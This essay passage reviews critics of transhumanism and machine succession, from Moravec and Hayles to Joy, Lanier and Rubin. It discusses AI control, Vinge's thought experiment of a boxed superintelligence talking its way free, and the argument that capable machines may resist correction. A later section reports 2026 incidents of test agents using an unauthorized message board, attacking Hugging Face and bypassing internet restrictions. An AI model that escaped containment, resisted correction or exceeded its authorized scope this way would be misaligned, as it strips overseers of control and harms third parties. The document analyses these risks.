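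The philosopher Don Ihde accused transhumanists of worshipping an "Idol of Paradise". Max More rejected the charge in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, replying that paradise and perfection belong to religion. He had coined the word "extropia" as an alternative to "utopia", to describe a goal that people would keep approaching but never reach. He also denied that transhumanists found the body disgusting, calling it "a marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering", and pointed out that they had written a great deal about the dangers of advanced AI, more than he thought healthy.

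More was a reliable source on his own views, but speaking for "true" transhumanism let him exclude anyone who did sound religious. He conceded that some believers in the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding, might be prone to magical thinking, and the critics had written mostly about people like that.

More's argument with Ihde about forecasting was more useful because it concerned evidence. Ihde cited a survey of 1,500 technological predictions from 1890 to 1940, fewer than a third of which turned out well, and remarked that tossing a coin would do better. More replied that a coin has two sides, whereas a technology can develop in countless ways, so being right nearly a third of the time may be impressive. He was right about the coin, but how impressive the record is depends on how specific the predictions were, since faster aircraft are much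 easier to predict than the jet engine.

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford answered the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, who had called transhumanists naive about human sin. In Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, Blackford wrote that "Peters and I both have biases", since Peters was a theologian and he was an outspoken atheist. He also said that an idea's age does not discredit it. He was defending Peters's belief in divine intervention in history, but the same principle applies to a roboticist whose hopes resemble those of the Book of Revelation. Blackford's main complaint was that critics assembled a single creed from a few authors and then refuted it, when transhumanists agreed on almost nothing except that technology should improve human abilities.

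Other replies separate the wish from the grounds for it. Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, agreed that transhumanists and religious believers want some of the same things, including endless life, but said that transhumanists hope to get them through science. This distinction is right, but it leaves open whether the science is good enough. *A False Account of Transhumanism* (Cannon, 2024) replied to a physicist who had called transhumanism an "AI death cult". Cannon found it ironic that the charge so often came from people who themselves hoped for "immaterial heavens".

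Transhumanists have used the argument from motive too. A writer in The New Atlantis (2009) complained that the blogger Michael Anissimov had brought up religion to avoid a proper debate with his critics. The reply was a challenge to name one paper in which those critics engaged with the best transhumanist authors, such as Nick Bostrom. Each side thought the other was explaining why its opponents held their views instead of answering their arguments.

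Some opponents of transhumanism did not think it resembled a religion. Another contributor to The New Atlantis argued that biblical religion is about a God who made the world and expects certain conduct from people, and that transhumanism has nothing of the kind. By contrast, Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, count transhumanism as a religion because they define religion by experiences that shape a person's identity. Readers can judge the forecast without settling this dispute, because the definition of religion doesn't affect the price of computing.

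### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Moravec claimed both that machine succession would happen and that it would be good, and his motives matter more to the second claim. If a friend recommends a house because it has no garden, it helps to know whether the friend hates gardening. Likewise, readers who learn that Moravec was bored by the human soap opera have reason to wonder whether they would enjoy his future as much as he would.

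In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, the theologian DeLashmutt (2006) kept to this kind of criticism. He first thought Moravec and Kurzweil's main fault was reducing people to patterns, but came to think that making technology an object of "ultimate concern" was more serious. The phrase comes from the theologian Paul Tillich, who used it for whatever a person cares about above everything else. Tillich saw nothing wrong with awe at a great ship or aircraft, as long as the awe extended to the people who built and used it. A reader could accept this criticism and still expect Moravec's robots to arrive when he predicted.

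Motives also matter when people choose whom to trust with a decision. Someone who would not mind if humanity disappeared may accurately predict when it will happen, but is a poor candidate to design the machines or write the laws that govern them.

A believer's wishes can even make the forecast more likely to come true. The girl in Freud's example cannot produce a prince by wishing for one, but an engineer who longs for intelligent machines can help build them. The political scientist Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, draws a comparison with the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, and so helped create modern capitalism. That effect did not depend on hell being real. Farrell tentatively suggests that hopes of eternal life may likewise have helped fund AI models that would otherwise have looked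 too speculative. If so, a critic who shows that powerful people hold this faith has given a reason to take the prospect of intelligent machines more seriously.

### The same argument against people who fear AI

In the 1990s, critics used the argument from motive against people who welcomed machine succession. Critics now also use it against people who fear succession. Syed Mustafa Ali, who complained that Geraci had left out race and colonialism, helped extend the argument in this way with an essay whose title connected "existential risk" with "White Crisis". Geraci and Robinson published the essay in their symposium. In the same symposium, the anthropologist Beth Singler traced both the hopes and the fears about AI to anxiety.

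The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of the case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. Gebru and Torres thought companies used talk of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid answering for the harm their products were already doing.

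Huxley's opinions are not evidence about whether AGI is coming or whether anyone could control it. But Gebru and Torres also argued that engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose, while nobody can say what tests would show that a system meant to do everything is safe. They concluded that researchers should build tools for defined tasks. This argument is strong and does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry, and someone who feared losing control of AI could adopt it unchanged.

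Torres and Gebru had been using the acronym for some time before the paper appeared, and in 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes replied for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist organization. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumped together mutually contradictory philosophies. They were right that the seven movements disagree, but several people, including Bostrom, have belonged to more than one, so it is reasonable to study them together. This overlap does not show that the movements share a creed, and even if they did, the creed could contain a correct forecast.

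Adam Becker, a physicist and science writer, criticized what he called the "ideology of technological salvation" in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Farrell, Becker traced it through Kurzweil, Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected a glorious future if people got AI right and extinction if they got it wrong. Becker did not think such visions inherently stupid, and he also gave reasons against them, including the physical limits to growth. He argued that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are "social problems, requiring social solutions", which a superintelligent machine would not supply. He may be right, but a machine that could not end inequality might still do great damage.

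According to Religion News Service, Becker added in *The Atlantic* that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation, even when they are sincere. His example was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to stop companies from building it, which is unlikely to help sales. Even if the warning does help the companies, that has no bearing on whether it is true.

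Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for fear. Farrell recounts that Yudkowsky and his circle began as optimists and grew more pessimistic, against their own hopes. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He resembles the reluctant roboticist in the worked example more than the enthusiast. Critics can suggest other motives, such as the pleasure of being one of the few who can save the world. But sceptics have motives too. It is comfortable to believe that nothing terrible will happen, and people who want attention for present harms have a reason to call other warnings a distraction.

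Thelot takes the argument furthest, dividing an apocalyptic story into six stages, which are a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trial, near destruction, a rescuer's intervention and a paradise. Fears about AI fit the pattern, with the researcher who learns to control the machine as the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". But Thelot has to take the paradise from the optimists, because many of the pessimists expect everyone to die. Thelot's own example of a non-religious version is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. A government would be making a serious mistake if it ignored astronomers because their warning resembled the Book of Revelation.

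Recent theological critics have mostly been more careful. Peters took up Becker's phrase with approval. In *Technological Salvation?*, Peters (2025) objects to trusting technology to protect humanity from every threat, and quotes *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, which calls it idolatry to put a human creation in God's place. Blackford had replied to Peters years earlier that people can be cautious about progress without any theology. Becker, who has no doctrine of sin, is an example. Peters does not treat the fear of AI as a delusion. He says the ethical task is to keep AI aligned with human values, which is also what many of the people Becker criticizes say they are trying to do.

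## What the critics saw and missed about the danger

Most of the critics asked why anyone would want machine succession. Hayles also considered how frightened people should be of it. The conclusion of *How We Became Posthuman* begins with the terror that the word "posthuman" arouses, which she finds easy to understand. Moravec, her colleague Michael Dyer and many others expected intelligent machines to displace humans as the dominant form of life. They thought humans could either die out like the dinosaurs or "hang on for a while longer by becoming machines themselves". The prospect reminded her of Warren McCulloch, who in old age called man "about the nastiest, most destructive of all the animals" and saw no reason why machines shouldn't take over if they could have more fun than people.

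She then argues that people have reason to be less afraid, because intelligent machines do not share the long evolutionary history that produced the human body and affects human behaviour "at every level of thought and action". She therefore sees "a limit to how seamlessly humans can be articulated with intelligent machines", and says that with this limit in view the terror "tends away from the apocalyptic" and towards a more moderate view of social and technological change.

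If people and machines differ that much, a person can't simply turn into a machine. This answers the fear of uploading but not the fear of displacement, since one kind of creature can displace another without merging with it. Hayles also changes what she means by displacement. At first it means the end of human dominance on Earth, but a page later her example is the robotic arms in Japanese and American assembly plants, which took people's jobs in factories that people still owned.

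### Two meanings of control

Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers can calculate but only people can judge, and that people must not hand their judgment over to machines. Weiss reports that Weizenbaum called it obscene to substitute a computer for a human function that involves respect, understanding and love.

Hayles replied to Weizenbaum that neural networks and expert programs had cast doubt on the claim that machines can't make sophisticated judgments, sometimes more accurate than people's. That point has held up well. She also argued that his demand for human control depended on the liberal humanist subject, who acts by conscious choice. If conscious choice is the essence of being human, giving it up is a catastrophe, and she thought this explained the "urgency, even panic" in his writing. In her view, conscious agency had never really been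 in control, and the conscious mind only imagines its mastery.

That second reply conflates two meanings of control. One is whether a person's conscious mind governs the rest of that person, which is a question for psychology. The other is whether people can stop a machine that is doing something they don't want. A mother who thinks free will is an illusion can still take the car keys away from her teenage son. Cybernetics, the subject of Hayles's book, even defines control in a way that doesn't require a self. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by comparing it with a setting and correcting the difference.

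Weizenbaum also had an argument that did not rely on any claim about the essence of humanity. One chapter of his book describes programs that organizations can no longer do without but nobody understands any more, because so many people have altered them over the years. If nobody knows how a system reaches its decisions, it is hard to tell when a decision is wrong and harder to fix the cause. This is just as good a reason for caution even if people are loose collections of agents, as Hayles thought.

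Weiss complained that Hayles rejected autonomy "out of hand" because of its association with domination. His complaint also applies to rejecting control of machines for that reason. People have done terrible things to dominate nature and one another, but that does not make it wrong to want to be able to switch off a weapon.

Hayles's model for how people and machines work together was the navigation team on a ship, whose members worked out a new division of labour when the steering failed. They succeeded partly because charts and calculators have no goals and every sailor wanted the ship to get home. She did not ask what would happen if one part of such a system pursued a different goal.

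Norbert Wiener, to whom she devotes a chapter, had asked that question. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he wrote that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. He liked to illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

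### "Scare scenarios"

Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher of technology, doubted there would be much to control. In *An interview/dialogue with Albert Borgmann and N. Katherine Hayles* (1999), he and Hayles discussed whether a machine could have written the e-mail containing their first question. Borgmann said that only artificial intelligence could make people seriously unsure, and that it was not feasible. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, people who talked to it and to a person for five minutes picked the program as the human 73% of the time.

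Borgmann worried mainly about machines that work well. In a house that takes care of every chore, he said, people would become "the passive content of their sophisticated container" and spend their free time on electronic entertainment. This criticism has held up better than his forecast. It also applies to Moravec's plan for robots to support a retired humanity, even if the robots never turn against anyone.

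In the same dialogue, Hayles acknowledged a more immediate danger. As computers spread through the environment, she said, people no longer control everything, and in automated weapon systems they may not control the crucial decisions. But she advised against "scare scenarios", arguing that people have relied on tools for thinking since they drew animals on cave walls. She imagined some of the cave painters' contemporaries warning that fire could get out of control and destroy its users. Fire occasionally does, she said, but nobody would now want to live without it.

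The comparison with fire shows that danger is not always a sufficient reason to give up a technology, but it is a poor guide to intelligent machines. A fire cannot change its plans in response to attempts to stop it, as an intelligent machine might. People also learned to live with fire by surviving many small fires, but if a machine could prevent its makers from correcting it, they might not get a second chance.

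Asked where to draw the line between human and machine decisions, Hayles proposed a practical test: what can computers do, "and how reliably can they do it?" This is better than Weizenbaum's ban in advance, but reliability can be hard to measure. She gave the example of the X-29, an experimental fighter with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a human to fly alone. Three computers ran the same software and voted on each action. Suppose that each computer breaks down on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least two break down on the same flight is

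$$3 \times 0.001^2 \times 0.999 + 0.001^3 \approx 0.000003$$

or about three in a million. But a mistake in the software would be present in all three computers, which would then vote unanimously for the wrong action. A company that used copies of one AI model to supervise each other would face the same problem.

The X-29 shows that a person can stay in control without making every decision. Its pilot left the constant small adjustments to the computers but still chose where to go.

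### Joy reads Moravec as a warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was much more alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction. The danger he described would exist whichever of the two was right, since a robot could compete with people for land and electricity without being conscious.

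Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage on how people might lose control without the machines rebelling, by letting them make more and more decisions because they made better ones. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane, but did not think this answered the argument.

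Hayles had described a similar future with much less anxiety. She noted that programs could already sort e-mail, and expected machines to later make many decisions "invisible to human attention", leaving people free for other things. She was mainly interested in what people would gain from delegating these decisions, while Joy wanted to know whether they could stop. Both anticipated the AI agents of the 2020s fairly well.

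Joy then read Moravec's *Robot* and found support for Kaczynski's fears. Moravec compared humans with South America's marsupials. After the Isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Taxes on the robots might support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Joy called this "a textbook dystopia".

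The marsupials also show the flaw in Hayles's reassurance. The northern mammals' different evolutionary history did not protect the marsupials. It had given the newcomers slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems.

Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and had not succeeded to his own satisfaction. He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, and that a robotic future would probably not work out as planned. He also rejected Moravec's comparison of humans to parents, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. They may, but people can also get used to a dependence they would have refused if it had come all at once.

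Joy's article is weakest where it treats robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as one danger because all three might copy themselves. His most vivid examples are engineered plagues and "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply until they destroy the biosphere. A system that never copied itself could still do great harm if people depended on it and couldn't correct it.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up some kinds of research altogether. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international convention in 1972. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy did say that compliance would be difficult to check, especially for commercial technology. He also considered defensive shields but rejected them as too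 dangerous in themselves. He did not discuss how to design machines that would let people correct them.

His article also contains firsthand evidence, though from only one reader, for Dery's claim that visions of the future distract people from the present. Joy recalled that after reading Eric Drexler on nanotechnology in the 1980s, "I didn't feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present".

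In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid compared his argument to predictions from the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true. But a danger can be real even if the worst never happens, and fear of nuclear war was one reason governments negotiated treaties to make it less likely.

### Lanier on the danger of the belief

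The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought Joy feared the wrong thing. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that hardware was improving exponentially but denied that software was. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His much faster new one had to run overnight, because it had far more to index and other parts of the machine had not kept up. Software also "breaks before it bends", so small faults can stop a large program.

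Machine succession required a program that could design its own successors, and Lanier saw no sign that people could write one. Believers therefore hoped software would evolve by itself. He replied that things that change quickly usually can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots. His own "version of the Terror" was that the biotechnology industry faced decades of expensive trouble with programs that could not easily share data. In the longer run, if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he foresaw "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would have a job maintaining computers. He had argued elsewhere that this would be a great thing because it would mean full employment.

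Lanier thought the belief was already doing harm. He called it "cybernetic totalism" and listed six parts, including the ideas that people are only patterns of information and that computers will soon transform life on Earth. He thought AI was best understood as "a belief system instead of a technology". He pointed out that when a person can't tell a program from a human being, either the program has become more intelligent or the person has become less so. Americans already borrowed money they didn't need to raise the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. Lanier expected the ideology to get "a free ride" on powerful technologies because true believers were building them.

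The credit ratings are still a good example of people giving up their judgment to a machine that has none. Lanier's forecast about software has held up much worse. He had considered software that develops without a programmer's full understanding, and saw little in the results up to that point to suggest that it would improve software in general. The systems that now solve research-level mathematics problems learned most of their abilities from data, without anyone programming them line by line.

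He was right that ordinary software would remain fragile, but he assumed the fragile software would be inside the robots. It can also be in the systems people build to contain them.

### Parents or prey

In a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, the American political scientist Charles Rubin described machine succession as a project of human extinction. He came closer than the other humanist critics to the argument that now dominates writing on AI risk. Moravec expected the machines to treat people as parents, but Rubin asked why they wouldn't treat an unsuccessful competitor as prey. He wrote that human moral limits suit "our particular biological nature" and that beings without it "are unlikely to find such limits as compelling".

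Rubin also considered the reply that something human might survive in the machines, as some people believe a reptile's brain survives in humans. He answered that evolution keeps old parts because it can only build on what is already there. Machines that redesign themselves could choose what to keep, and the enthusiasts' own complaints about human nature suggested the machines would keep very little that was human.

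Hayles and Rubin started from the same premise, that machines do not share our evolutionary history. She took it as a reason for less terror and he took it as a reason for less trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the first writers to study AI risk systematically, developed the second conclusion in more detail. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People care about children, fairness and one another partly because of how their ancestors evolved.
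2. A machine without that ancestry will have only the aims that its design and training give it.
3. Greater intelligence makes a machine better at achieving its aims, but does not by itself make the aims kinder.
4. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a very capable machine may resist correction even if nobody gave it a reason to dislike people.

In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 chapter that such a machine "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but would use people's atoms for another purpose.

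Language models weaken the second step because they learn much of what people have written about kindness and fairness. But they also learn what people have written about fraud and revenge, and a system can describe a value accurately without acting on it. The fourth step applies most strongly to systems that pursue a goal over a long time, such as an agent that works on its own for hours, and less to a chatbot that answers one question.

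Rubin differed from Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly over what to do. He saw little promise in limiting the power of computers, because they were too useful and there was no natural place to stop. He wanted people to defend love, courage and charity against the idea that these are only mechanisms, so that the promise of the machines would be less tempting. This could persuade someone to refuse an upload, but it would do little to restrain a machine that was already running. Yudkowsky treated that as a problem for engineers, who would have to build machines that started with the right aims and kept them as they improved.

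Moravec had already raised this problem himself when he admitted that his scheme of built-in laws for robots was unstable. The humanist and feminist critics wrote much more about his brain surgeon than about those laws.

Vernor Vinge, whom Dery placed among the believers in technological salvation, had also discussed control in a 1993 essay. He wrote that an age of superhuman machines could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility, and he doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

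In fairness to the critics, hardly any computer scientists were working on the problem in the 1990s either. Hayles and Dery were responding to the stories that roboticists chose to tell, and most of the drama in those stories was about uploading.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily correct them. Several incidents in 2026 partly met this definition. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

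The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped a planned release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

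None of these incidents involved an uploaded person, and people could see that the agents had done something wrong without deciding whether they were conscious. METR found no sign of hatred and judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. This fits the fourth step of the argument about AI risk, in which a system does harm while pursuing some other goal.

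The evidence has limits, because OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been booking flights. The companies also regained control, and nothing suggests that the agents wanted to replace humanity. But correction was slow, and Wiener had warned about machines that people could not interrupt in time. The attack took place on July 11–13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

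The incidents also test a common humanist view of machines. DeLashmutt described technologies as tools that serve human will, and referred to their "transparent and predictable nature". That description is hard to apply to an unauthorized message board. His conclusion that moral responsibility belongs to the people who design and use technology still holds. The agents did things nobody had asked for, but people chose to run the tests and made the mistakes in setting them up.

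### Praise, inevitability and consent

The critics were right that some people were praising the replacement of humanity. Rubin found the "wholehearted advocacy" of this replacement more remarkable than the prediction that it would happen. One book he discusses, by Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, sums up the case against human life as "First we suffer, then we die." He also noticed that the enthusiasts' assumptions make it "speciesism" to think that humans deserve to survive. Fourteen years later, in *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page used much the same word against Elon Musk for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

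This does not make advocates of succession the main source of danger. Engineers who care about humanity can still configure a test badly, and the companies involved in the 2026 incidents said they wanted to keep AI under human control.

Critics also said that the enthusiasts presented machine succession as inevitable when it was a choice. Lanier compared their "doctrine of historical predestination" with Marxism. Rubin called two separate arguments "obviously thin": that evolution requires machine succession, and that if one group doesn't build the machines, another will. He was right about the first, because evolutionary theory doesn't imply that a species must arrange its own extinction.

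The argument about rivals is stronger. A company that stops work on its own may achieve little if its competitors carry on, and each competitor is in the same position. Rubin himself later listed the commercial, military and medical incentives that would drive the research. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI announced the pause after another agent got past its internet restrictions in September 2026. So a developer can stop, at least for a time. Making everyone stop would require agreements and a way to check compliance, and Joy was the only one of these critics who gave much thought to how to do that.

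The complaint that a few people were choosing for everyone has held up best. Rubin asked whether the enthusiasts' "we" included "a Chinese peasant or an African tribesman". Joy asked who would answer for the people left behind if a few escaped into space. Noble had similarly criticized the closed brotherhoods of engineers, whose pursuit of salvation he thought threatened human survival. In 2026 Hugging Face had no say in the test that led to an attack on it. People outside the AI companies can therefore object to the risks they bear without first proving that machines will replace humanity.

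But the complaint is a better argument for giving the public a say than for any particular policy. A small group that banned the research would also be deciding for everyone else, including patients the research might have cured.

### Judging a story

The critics' best defence is that they were judging a story that influential people told in the 1990s and its effect on those who believed it, and were not trying to forecast. DeLashmutt, for example, objected that writers like Moravec valued the present only as a means to the future they predicted. This would be a fault in their outlook even if every date they gave turned out to be correct.

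Stories also affect what people build, which gives critics a reason to intervene early. Hayles wrote that "the best possible time to contest for what the posthuman means is now," before certain ideas became very hard to change. She wanted versions of the posthuman that would help humans and other life survive. If engineers take their goals partly from stories, persuading them that people are more than information could change which machines they try to make.

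This defence covers most of what the feminist critics wrote about care and what Midgley wrote about contempt for the living world, but it does not cover the critics' forecasts. Borgmann said that artificial intelligence was not feasible, and Lanier said that software would stay mediocre. Hayles told her readers that the terror need not be apocalyptic, and advice about how much to fear something implies a forecast of how bad it is likely to be.

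Even as a judgment of the story, the criticism left out an important condition Moravec had set, that robots would support humanity only as long as the laws built into their motives held. A critic could have asked who would write those laws, whose interests they would protect and what would happen when a robot found a way round them, without predicting that anyone would build the robots.
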